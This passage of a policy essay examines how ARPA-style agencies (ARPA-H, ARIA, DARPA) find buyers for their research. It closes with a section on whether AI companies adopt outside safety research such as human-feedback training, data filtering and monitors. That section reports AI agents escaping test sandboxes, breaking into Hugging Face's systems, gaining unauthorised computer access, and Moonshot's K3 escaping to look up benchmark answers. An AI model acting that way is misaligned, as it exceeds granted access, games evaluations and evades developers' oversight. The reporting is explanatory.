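Moderna's three agreements came to about $2.5 billion, roughly a hundred times its DARPA award. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. The government gave the doses away, so insurers and hospitals did not have to decide whether the vaccine was worth the price. In effect, the orders let the vaccine skip most of the steps that the heart implant would face.

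Pfizer paid for its own development work, and the government agreed to pay only for doses that the FDA had authorised. A similar arrangement had failed with VaxGen, but Pfizer was one of the world's largest drug companies and could afford to lose the money. Moderna had never sold a product, and the government paid for its trials as well as its doses. Purchase orders can evidently be enough for a rich company, but a small one may also need funding during development.

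The effect of the American orders is hard to judge, because other governments were also buying and Pfizer would probably have developed a vaccine anyway, given the size of the likely market. The orders most likely affected how soon companies built factories and how many doses they had ready. They could not make a weak vaccine work. CureVac had received the larger DARPA award, but its first Covid-19 vaccine was only 48 percent effective in its main trial, and the company withdrew it.

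The case also supports DARPA's practice of funding work before there is a buyer. Moderna could design its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence because it had spent years on the method. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and private investors were also early funders. The first large customer was the health department rather than the armed services DARPA was set up to serve.

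The market shrank when the emergency ended. Moderna's revenue rose from $60 million in 2019 to $18.5 billion in 2021, then fell to $3.2 billion in 2024. The federal government had agreed to pay Moderna up to $766 million for a bird flu vaccine, but the health department cancelled the awards in May 2025, along with the government's right to buy doses. That August, the department announced it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. A built-in customer can create a market quickly, but a company that depends on the government for sales can lose them when political priorities change.

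### How ARPA-H looks for adopters

Most of ARPA-H's programs have no built-in customer like BARDA. In its budget request for 2027, the *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, the agency says it aims for rapid adoption by the commercial market or further development by other funders, such as venture capital and private equity firms. This is much the same strategy as ARPA-E's.

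The agency's office for this work, first called the Project Accelerator Transition Innovation Office, is now the Office of Commercialization. In *DBWA Accelerating Program Transition* (2025), a set of ARPA-H slides, the office advises research teams to "work backwards" from where an invention might go after the award. For example, an established company might take it over, or the researchers might found a start-up. The choice affects the research, because a large manufacturer may want evidence that the heart implant fits its production line, while a start-up may need patents and a prototype that impresses investors.

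ARPA-H also gets outside help through partnership intermediary agreements, which let a nonprofit with commercial experience deal with companies and universities on the agency's behalf. Digitalis Commons' *The agreement seeks to expedite breakthrough health and healthcare innovations for patients* (2023) announced the first such agreement, with the nonprofit affiliate of a venture capital firm. The current head of the commercialization office, Neil Wyant, came from the investment arm of a Cleveland hospital system, according to ARPA-H. He should know something about what hospitals buy as well as what investors want.

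ARPA-H program managers have to think about users before they get any money. The agency adapted a list of questions from George Heilmeier, the DARPA director who would not build a stealth aircraft without the Air Force's backing. Sekar and Gallo report that the agency added a question about how a program will address cost, access and the user's experience. Once research begins, ARPA-H pays teams only as they reach milestones.

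The law allows FDA staff to meet with ARPA-H about projects still in development, which could help a team avoid running a trial that the FDA would later reject. According to Hughes (2026), in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*, the agency is investing $62 million in ADVOCATE, a program to build AI agents that help manage heart disease, and the work could create a route to approval for other medical AI. That route would be useful even if ADVOCATE's own software failed. Insurers would still have to decide whether to pay for an AI agent.

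A focus on commercial potential may also lead ARPA-H away from some useful research. Its MATRIX project, run by the nonprofit Every Cure, uses machine learning to look for new uses of existing drugs, especially for rare diseases. Many of these drugs are old and cheap, and a company that paid for a trial might earn nothing from a good result because competitors could sell the same drug. An agency that judged projects mainly by their appeal to investors would probably not have funded MATRIX.

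Sampat and Cook-Deegan raised a related problem about price. ARPA-H can use flexible contracts that avoid some of the usual public rights over inventions, including the government's power to step in when a company does not offer a product on reasonable terms. Weaker public rights may attract investors, but a high price could then make insurers and hospitals less willing to adopt the invention. ARPA-H is also exploring ways to recover some of its investment from successful products, which could deter investors.

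### What counts as success

ARPA-H considers a team ready for transition once it has shown that its idea works. The transition could be the start of a clinical trial, a step towards regulatory approval or funding from another investor. The heart implant would therefore count as having transitioned when its large trial began, perhaps ten years before Medicare decided to pay for it.

ARPA-H says it measures success by affordable health outcomes and lives saved rather than by patents or publications, but none of the performance measures in its 2027 budget request counts transitions, approvals, sales or patients. The measures include the number of program managers, which was 27 in 2025 against a target of 50, and the share of money committed within the first year, which was 6.9 percent against a target of 60 percent. If that percentage applies to the agency's whole $1.5 billion budget, it committed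 about $104 million. The rest was not necessarily lost, because ARPA-H has usually had more than a year to commit its money.

One of the discontinued measures was how often programs used ARPA-H's customer experience and investor hubs, set up to help with user testing and finding investors. Programs used the hubs 18 times in 2025, but that figure does not show whether any of those teams found a customer.

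### What Congress has decided about the budget

Congress gave ARPA-H $1 billion for 2022 and $1.5 billion for each year from 2023 to 2026. The Trump administration requested $945 million for 2026 and the House agreed, but the final law provided the $1.5 billion that the Senate had proposed. The same week, ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees, according to Mondaq's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. It had also ended three programs in 2025, including work on hospital cybersecurity.

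For 2027, the administration has again asked for $945 million for ARPA-H, a cut of 37 percent. The agency's first director, Renee Wegrzyn, expected most programs to cost between $50 million and $100 million, so the $555 million difference would pay for about five to eleven of them. This time the House bill keeps the agency at $1.5 billion, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 in June.

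The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on November 16. Congress had not agreed on a final amount by early December, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### Results after four years

ARPA-H has invested more than $3 billion and started over two dozen programs. Its 2027 budget request lists several technical achievements but no FDA approval and no product on sale. One team has printed a full-sized structure of a human heart in four hours, and its goal is to print a working heart in under an hour. Teams in the agency's joint-repair program, NITRO, have regenerated cartilage with a single injection, and researchers working towards eye transplants have regrown a severed optic nerve.

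MATRIX has come closest to ordinary medical care. It has compared more than 3,000 drugs with 22,000 diseases and scored each of the nearly 67 million pairs for how well the drug might work. ARPA-H credits MATRIX's tools with finding a combination of treatments for a man with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, after everything else had failed. He recovered enough to walk out of intensive care.

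MATRIX could reach a patient quickly because the FDA had already approved the drugs for other diseases, and doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a new purpose. The project did not need a factory or a new approval, although insurers can refuse to pay for such uses. One recovery is weak evidence that the scores are reliable. Testing their reliability would require trials of many of the suggested treatments, including some that fail.

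Researchers in DIGIHEALS, an ARPA-H cybersecurity program, helped find serious flaws in a patient monitor that many hospitals use, then tested the manufacturer's fixes and found that some had introduced new flaws. Hospitals could act on this information without buying anything from ARPA-H. In a separate demonstration, a team of six to eight people got a 20-bed emergency department working again 34 minutes after a ransomware attack.

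It is too early to tell whether ARPA-H's lack of a single customer has kept its inventions from patients. The agency announced its first program, NITRO, in May 2023 and was still starting others in June 2026, according to Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026). Choosing teams usually takes several months, and the research then lasts a few years. Even if everything goes well, a product that needs a large trial and a Medicare decision might not reach many patients until the late 2030s.

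By law, the National Academies must evaluate ARPA-H within five years of the December 2022 act that formally established it, so the review is due by the end of 2027. The reviewers can check whether programs met their milestones and teams found investors, and they may see some early trial results. For most products, it will be too early to know whether Medicare will pay for them or hospitals will buy them.

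## What can replace a missing buyer?

ARPA-E and ARPA-H both employ advisers who help research teams find investors and customers. The advisers can learn what a utility or a hospital wants but cannot make it test or buy anything. Governments, charities and companies have tried other ways to get new technology tested or bought, including test sites, promises to buy and laws that require someone to buy. None of these does everything a built-in customer can, so an agency might combine several.

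### Military bases as test sites

The Defense Department has two programs for environmental and energy technology, both managed by one office. The Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program (SERDP), formed in 1990, pays for research. The Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), formed in 1995, tests the results of that research, and promising technologies from elsewhere, on military land and in military buildings. When a technology does well, ESTCP works with the people who run the bases to install it.

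Jeff Marqusee, who designed and directed the programs, explained the economics in a statement quoted by Bonvillian and Van Atta. If ESTCP tests ten technologies and one is highly successful, the Pentagon can install that one in a hundred places, which is enough to make it profitable. Suppose each test costs $2 million and the successful technology saves a base $500,000 a year. A hundred bases would save $50 million a year, so the Pentagon would recover the $20 million spent on testing in about five months, before counting installation costs.

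Ordinary builders are poor first customers because most are local firms with little capital that do almost no research. They want to see a new heating system work in somebody else's building first. The Pentagon had about 500 installations and 300,000 buildings when Bonvillian and Van Atta were writing, around 2011, and its 2012 budget had $30 million for testing energy technology on bases. ESTCP's projects at the time included a heat pump for cold climates, developed with researchers at Purdue University.

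The programs have been especially useful for problems the Pentagon already had. Old firing ranges contain unexploded shells among a much larger amount of harmless scrap. An ordinary metal detector cannot distinguish the two, so clean-up crews had to dig up nearly everything. SERDP funded sensors and software that estimate the size and shape of a buried object. ESTCP began testing them on former ranges in 2007, and the Pentagon's clean-up contractors later adopted them. In this case the Pentagon was a built-in customer, since it was responsible for the problem and had to pay for the solution.

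The Pentagon can only partly replace a civilian agency's own customer. Military bases are good places to test ARPA-E's heat pumps and batteries, and base staff will maintain any equipment the bases keep. But bases are poorly suited to testing equipment for a city's electricity grid, and the Pentagon has no obligation to buy equipment that passes its tests.

### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a stated specification. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Drug companies had little reason to make these vaccines for poor countries, which could not pay much for them. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to change this.

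*Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes a deal in which donors paid a premium of $3.50 a dose on a company's early doses, on top of a price of at most $3.50. In return, the company agreed to keep supplying the vaccine for years at that price without the premium. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. This was 15 percent of the donors' annual target of 200 million doses, so each company could earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, which was enough to pay the premium on about its first 64 million doses.

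Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that by 2020 companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one. They estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommended more checks on the estimates.

Even if the figure of 700,000 is right, the commitment accounts for only part of it. Donors would probably have bought some pneumococcal vaccine anyway, as they did with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the world average nearly five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did, which suggests that the commitment helped. But the two vaccines also differ in other ways, so this one comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to the money.

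The commitment is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can lead to an invention. GlaxoSmithKline's vaccine already had European approval when the donors signed, and Pfizer's was close to approval. The money mostly gave the companies a reason to build more capacity and accept a low long-term price. An ARPA-style agency usually has a prototype but no factory, and its results may be ten years from approval.

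### How large does a commitment have to be?

Suppose a company could develop a new vaccine for $200 million, with a 40 percent chance of success. Each dose would cost $2 to make, and a group of donors would want 100 million doses.

Without a commitment, the donors could offer just $2.10 a dose once the company had spent the $200 million. The company would be better off accepting than selling nothing, even though it would never recover its research costs. If it expects this, it will not start the research. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) model it formally in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. In their model, a commitment works by fixing the price before the company invests.

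Making the doses would cost $200 million. The company succeeds only 40 percent of the time, so a success has to bring in $200 million ÷ 0.4, or $500 million, on top of the production cost. In general:

smallest commitment = production cost + (development cost ÷ chance of success)

Here that is $700 million, or $7 a dose. With any less, the company would lose money on average.

The donors have a 40 percent chance of paying $700 million, or $280 million on average. They would pay the same on average if they gave the company a $200 million research grant and then bought any successful vaccine at cost. The advantage of the commitment is that the donors owe nothing if the vaccine fails, and the company has to judge for itself whether the research is worth trying. The disadvantage is that the company has to fund the $200 million of research upfront. Pfizer could do this for its Covid-19 vaccine,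 but VaxGen could not for its anthrax vaccine.

The table shows how the smallest commitment changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Smallest commitment |
|---|---|
| None | $700 million |
| The company sees an 80 percent chance that the donors will pay | $875 million |
| The company sees a 50 percent chance that the donors will pay | $1.4 billion |
| A stricter specification halves the chance of success | $1.2 billion |
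| Payment comes seven years after the research spending, and investors want 10 percent a year | About $1.2 billion |
| The vaccine has already passed its trials, and only a $100 million factory remains | $300 million |

The second and third rows assume that the company makes the doses before it finds out whether the donors will pay. Doubt then raises the amount donors must promise, because the company risks its production costs as well as its research spending. If the company sees only a 50 percent chance of payment, the donors must promise twice as much, and a company that doubts a promise of $700 million may well doubt one of $1.4 billion even more. Making the original promise credible costs less. The World Bank did this for the pneumococcal donors by guaranteeing their money, so the companies would be paid even if a government changed its mind.

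A government agency may find this difficult if it depends on annual budgets. The health department cancelled its agreements for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in 2025, and the next company offered one will presumably ask for a higher price or more money in advance.

A specification can be too strict. The donors might insist on 90 percent protection when 70 percent would save most of the same lives. If the stricter requirement halved the chance of success, a company pursuing a $700 million commitment would lose $100 million on average, so no company would try, and the donors would spend nothing but get no vaccine.

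The donors might also forget to specify a storage temperature. A company could then meet every requirement, and the donors would owe $700 million for a vaccine that must be kept at −70°C, which few rural clinics can do. The pneumococcal donors reduced this risk by paying only for doses that countries asked for, but this left the companies with the risk that countries would ask for fewer doses than expected.

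Timing matters, as the last row of the table shows. Kremer and his co-authors found that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far the product has been developed. A commitment made late in development is much smaller because the company has already taken the scientific risk. For the same reason, it does little to encourage the research that an ARPA-style agency funds.

### Frontier and carbon removal

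Frontier applies a similar idea to removing carbon dioxide from the air. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched the fund in April 2022 and promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030. Few other customers existed, because a buyer of carbon removal gets nothing it can use.

Frontier pays some very young companies in advance to remove small amounts of carbon dioxide, which gives them money while they are still developing their methods. It signs offtake agreements with more mature companies, under which it pays an agreed price once they have removed the carbon dioxide. The advance payments deal with VaxGen's problem, but Frontier loses its money if a company fails.

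Frontier announced its first offtake agreement in 2023, with Charm Industrial, which turns crop waste into a thick oil and pumps it underground. Charm agreed to remove 112,000 tons by 2030 for $53 million, or about $473 a ton. Frontier looks for methods that could eventually cost less than $100 a ton. If Charm's cost per ton fell by 20 percent with each doubling of its total output, it would take seven doublings to fall below $100, and by then Charm would have removed about 14 million tons. At an average of $150 a ton, removing that much would cost more than $2 billion, about twice Frontier's original budget.

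Frontier can pay for the first units but probably can't fund even one method until its price is low. Its members buy voluntarily and can stop after 2030. Governments would most likely have to pay for carbon removal or require it before the market could grow much larger.

Frontier asks for carbon dioxide that stays out of the air for more than a thousand years, and suppliers can use crop waste, crushed rock or anything else that works. So a buyer can make a commitment without knowing what the invention will look like, provided that it can measure the result. Measurement can be hard, though. Measuring oil as it goes down a well is fairly simple, but working out how much carbon dioxide a field of crushed rock has absorbed takes a lot of sampling and some modelling.

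Many of DARPA's best results would not have met this condition. For example, the armed services learned what they wanted from the Predator, a long-endurance drone, only by flying it. A commitment suits a vaccine much better, because doctors already know which disease they want to prevent and how to run a trial.

### German solar power and the effects of a guaranteed price

Germany created demand for solar panels by law. From April 2000, grid operators had to connect solar installations and buy their electricity for 20 years at a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff. The first rate was about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price. A household whose roof produced 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year would earn nearly €1,400 from it. The grid operators passed the cost on to electricity customers, so the government did not need to budget for it each year.

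The law reduced the rate for new installations in most years, which put pressure on manufacturers to lower their prices, but in 2004 an amendment raised the rate for new rooftop systems from about 46 to about 57 cents. Because owners were paid only for electricity they delivered, they also had a reason to keep their panels working, which a one-off purchase would not have given them.

Germany's solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to more than 30 by the end of 2012. In 2010 it installed roughly two-fifths of the world's new solar capacity. Between 2000 and 2012, panel prices fell from around $5 per watt to less than $1, while world capacity grew about eightyfold, or a little more than six doublings. If prices had fallen by 20 percent with each doubling, they would have reached about $1.20, so growth in output could account for most of the fall.

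The tariff was one of several causes. Japan had supported rooftop solar in the 1990s, Spain and Italy later paid high tariffs too, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories with cheap loans and government help. But those factories needed customers, and Germany was their most dependable market for about a decade.

German electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge that covered all kinds of renewable energy. By 2014 it had reached 6.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €220 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The rest of the world got cheap solar panels without paying the surcharge. Much of the industry moved to China, and Q-Cells, a German company that had been the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012. A law can create a market for a technology without creating one for the companies or researchers a government has funded.

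A feed-in tariff can also lock in an existing design. Germany's tariff paid the same for a kilowatt-hour from any kind of solar panel, so buyers chose the cheapest one that a bank would finance, which was usually an ordinary silicon panel. Those sales made silicon panels even cheaper. By the time 1366 Technologies was ready to build a factory for its new wafer, it had to compete with an industry that had gained a decade of experience, paid for by German customers.

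A separate, higher rate for new designs would have helped. German law already set different rates for different technologies, paying much more for solar power than for wind power, which was far cheaper at the time. But officials then have to decide which designs qualify for the higher rate and when to end it, and the companies receiving it will ask for more time.

### Demonstration plants

A government can also pay for a full-scale plant to show that a technology works. This is useful when a prototype proves little about the finished product, as with a nuclear reactor, and when no private company will risk hundreds of millions of dollars on building the first one.

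Government-backed demonstration projects can be hard to stop. In the early 1970s Congress backed a demonstration reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The first estimate was about $400 million. Electric utilities, the intended customers, agreed to contribute a fixed sum of roughly $250 million, so taxpayers had to cover any increase. Ten years later the estimate had passed $3 billion. Uranium had also turned out to be more plentiful than planners expected, which removed much of the reason for the project. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, but Congress kept it going until 1983, and the reactor was never finished.

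By then the project had contractors, local jobs and supporters in Congress, but the utilities that were its customers had little of their own money at risk as the price rose. If they had owed half of every increase, they would probably have asked much sooner whether they still wanted the reactor. For this reason, the 50 percent cost share that energy law normally requires for demonstrations is a reasonable protection, although it also excludes start-ups that cannot raise their half.

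### Which functions each substitute supplies

The table compares these arrangements with the four functions of a customer. It includes ARPA-E's advisers because they are the most common substitute.

| Substitute | Identifies the problem | Tests prototypes | Pays for first units | Maintains the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advisers (ARPA-E) | Partly, by asking likely users | No | No | No |
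| Test sites (SERDP and ESTCP) | Yes, for military bases | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the base keeps it |
| Purchase commitment (pneumococcal vaccine) | Yes, in the specification | No, companies run the trials | Yes | Partly, through ten years of supply |
| Purchase fund (Frontier) | Yes, as a result to achieve | Partly, by checking what suppliers deliver | Yes | No |
| Guaranteed price (German solar power) | Only in broad terms | No | Yes | Yes, through payment for output |
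| Demonstration plant (Clinch River) | Partly | Yes, at full scale | Pays for one | No |

Several of these arrangements pay for first units, but only the test sites bring researchers and users together while the design can still change. A vaccine company that misunderstands a specification may not find out until it has spent its $200 million. Anita Jones worried mainly that civilian ARPAs would not know what their users could adopt. A purchase commitment does little to solve that problem unless the people who write it already know what users can adopt.

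The substitutes also suit different stages of development. An agency could test a battery on a military base, use the results to write a specification, and then ask a group of utilities to commit to buying the first thousand. Someone would have to organise all this, and a program manager who leaves after three to five years may be gone before the utilities agree.

### ARIA, an agency without a designated customer

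The United Kingdom had a chance to build in a customer when it planned its own ARPA-style agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In February 2021 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the proposal "a brand in search of a product". The committee thought questions about remit and governance would be much easier to answer if the agency served a clear client, probably a government department. It suggested the health department, the business and energy department and the Ministry of Defence (Dunton, 2021, *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*). It also wanted the agency to have no more than two central missions, given its planned budget of £800 million (Times Higher Education, 2021, *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder*).

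The government replied because ARIA did not exist yet. It preferred an "open mission" to benefit society and the economy through new technology, according to *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (Waitzman, 2021), a briefing for the House of Lords. It also wanted to "leave the door open" for ARIA to work with several departments as customers, according to the same briefing. Research Professional News reported that Amanda Solloway, then science minister, defended the open mission but conceded that each program would need a clear focus.

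The economist Pierre Azoulay suggested to MPs that April that an agency with scattered users needs a tech-to-market group like ARPA-E's, and that a good one needs a certain scale within a certain scope (Parallel Parliament, 2021). This is a reason for caution about ARIA, because its advisers would have to understand whatever markets its program directors chose, while ARPA-E's can specialise in energy.

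ARIA opened in January 2023, and by September 2025 it had committed about £450 million and launched ten broad areas of research, including robotics, crops, brain disorders and the climate. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, expected at least a dozen areas and perhaps as many as 20 in the first decade. With so many areas, each gets a small budget and probably has its own users.

Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, told MPs that if nobody else wants to take on a program after three to five years and it still depends on ARIA, "then that is a failure" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The test is sensible, but a program can pass it by finding another funder, which, like ARPA-E's follow-on funding, does not show that anyone uses the result.

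ARIA's program directors look for users field by field. Through one project, a UK non-profit that uses ultrasound to influence brain activity met a neurosurgeon in the National Health Service (NHS). ARIA is funding their clinical trial in patients whose depression does not respond to drugs. The NHS is a test site for this work and could become a very large customer, but it has not promised to buy anything. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program also looked early on for companies that could use its results.

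ARIA now sees regulators as more important than it did at first. Gur said he had initially kept the agency too far from policy because he did not want it to become political. The neurotechnology program had almost no contact with regulators when it started, but later came to treat them as very important. Clifford pointed out that regulation can create markets. He gave the example of open banking, the British rules that made banks share customers' data with the customers' permission, which allowed new companies to compete with the banks.

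ARIA also pays outside organisations, called activation partners, to help its researchers. Two leading seed investors, who fund companies at the earliest stage, have opened UK offices as part of this scheme. Another partner, Amodo Design, took three months to build a battery system for sensors in Greenland's extreme cold. ARIA's current chief executive thinks this would otherwise have taken at least 18 months. Such engineering help is useful, but it doesn't show who will buy the sensors.

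ARIA's links with possible government customers look weaker. The committee's chair asked whether the agency talks directly to the business department about new markets. Clifford replied that it generally reaches other departments through its sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. DARPA has military officers on its own staff. The government allowed for several customers in 2021, but a health official who might want ARIA's research would generally hear about it through another department.

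Kathleen Fisher, who had worked at DARPA twice, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that her appointment would raise questions about a shift towards defence research. A military customer might suit ARIA's work on robotics, but it would have little use for new crops.

Fisher has asked every program director for an "impact maximisation plan", according to ARIA's *100 days in* (2026). The directors must work out who will take over when ARIA leaves a field, why those people would be interested, and how the science will become something that improves lives. These are good questions, but DARPA's experience suggests a written plan achieves little unless someone senior keeps checking it. ARIA has so far spent modest sums on outside advice about how to answer them. Its 2026 contract list includes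 £30,000 for a consultant to help the neurotechnology teams plan their route to patients (ARIA, 2026).

Gur did not expect any of the first program directors to leave before about March 2027. Clifford's test will apply to their programs first.

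## Will AI companies take up safety research done elsewhere?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, detect when they do not, and limit the harm they can do. Its most direct customers are the companies that build the leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they alone decide how to train and run those models. A university group can publish a better way to detect hacking attempts, but only the company that runs a model used by millions of people can connect the method to it.

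An AI company can perform all four functions of a customer. It sees problems as they arise, and it can test a method on real conversations, pay to run it, and have its engineers maintain it. But nobody has authority over both the company and the outside researchers, as the Secretary of Defense has over both DARPA and the Air Force. In the cases below, a transition means that a company uses a method in models or systems it runs. Citing a paper or repeating its experiment doesn't count.

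### What a company gains

Some safety research improves the product, since a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. Other research protects the company from misuse and scandal, for example by stopping criminals from using the model to write malware. Companies have less reason to take up research on rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Such disasters include a model helping someone start an epidemic, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaping its developer's control.

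Suppose a company is considering three methods, each of which costs $20 million a year to run.

| What the method does | Expected gain to the company | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model more helpful, which adds $100 million to yearly profit | $100 million | $80 million |
| Cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million scandal from 10 percent to 5 percent | $25 million | $5 million |
| Cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent | $1 million | Loss of $19 million |

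The last row assumes that the company would bear only $2 billion of the disaster's cost before it went out of business. Society as a whole would gain $50 million a year from the method, well above its cost, but the company would lose money on it. Liability laws could change this by making the company pay for more of the harm.

It is also harder to tell whether protection against a rare disaster works. A company can find out within days whether users prefer a new model, and it can count the malware requests that a filter blocks. But if a disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the company learns almost nothing about its safeguard from ten years without a disaster. Meanwhile, a competitor that skips the safeguard can spend the $20 million on something else.

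The example includes only financial costs and benefits. Many people at these companies worry about such disasters, and managers may choose to pay for protection even if it loses money. An incident can also turn a remote risk into an immediate scandal.

This seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running at the time. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), dated August 31, describes a month of changes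 to the company's containment and monitoring.

Monitoring was not a new idea that summer. The attacks harmed outsiders, and both companies strengthened their defences after the harm became public. Two incidents are not much evidence, but they are what we would expect from the example.

### Learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method to reach a product dates from June 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can specify exactly. To teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions to reward the robot. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

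OpenAI was then a nonprofit that depended on donations, and DeepMind belonged to Google. OpenAI's researchers later applied the method to language models, first for simple changes of style and then for summaries. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a series of models trained this way, the default for its paying customers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, about five and a half years after the backflips.

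This transition was very successful, but OpenAI was largely adopting its own research. The idea partly predated the company, since university researchers had trained simple agents from human feedback in the 2000s. Turning it into a product that people would pay for required OpenAI's large language models and the staff to train them.

A later improvement did come from outside the companies. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices without building the second model that predicts them. Meta used it for Llama 3, released in April 2024. Meta reported that the method needed less computing for large models than the older approach and performed better.

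Rafailov's team published a method that was cheaper to use, easy to test and useful for making a better product. Under those conditions, companies took it up in less time than the Pentagon's budget process takes. Their response is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a method that made a model safer but a slightly worse product.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Companies usually make models safer by training them to refuse harmful requests. This does not work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. An alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it.

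In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. The rest could go to a small AI classifier for a closer look. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage.

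The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about dangerous biology and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the protection by retraining the models on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing biology. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. An important weakness was that the models could still use the missing information if they were given it in a prompt or through a search tool.

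The researchers behind this work came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The cloud computing company CoreWeave donated processors to EleutherAI, and a fellowship in Cambridge partly supported Kyle O'Brien.

OpenAI was already filtering training data before *Deep Ignorance* came out, so the paper was not the origin of what companies do now. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had reused filters from GPT-4o for its new open-weight model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than a year before *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic published its own experiment on August 19, 2025, within days of Goldman's article. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological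 and nuclear weapons, which cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. The Anthropic paper and *Deep Ignorance* came out so close together that neither is likely to have prompted the other. O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the Anthropic paper in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* because the two teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods.

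The outside paper's main contribution was therefore public evidence. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several companies had mentioned filtering, but none had said exactly what they removed or how they checked the results. O'Brien's team released its models and code, which a developer without a large safety department could use.

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and measured the effect. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that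 was much better at hacking than K3.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still excellent at programming. It scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most customers probably lost little, since few of them want to hack into other people's computers. The cuts may matter more to security staff, who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems.

Moonshot had reasons to want the protection. K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the release also came amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. A year earlier, O'Brien had written that he wanted to try filtering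 out hacking knowledge while keeping ordinary programming skills. This doesn't show that his work influenced Moonshot, which could have had the same idea or copied OpenAI.

Adoption can also go wrong when a company takes only the easy part of a result. O'Brien has since written that he worries companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. An attacker can still train an open-weight model on the filtered information or supply it in a prompt. His team had tested filtering alongside a second safeguard that made such information harder to use, but a combined attack defeated both.

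### Monitors that look inside the model

A monitor checks what a model is doing while people use it. A company can add one to a model already on sale, without waiting for its next big training run as it would for a training-data filter.

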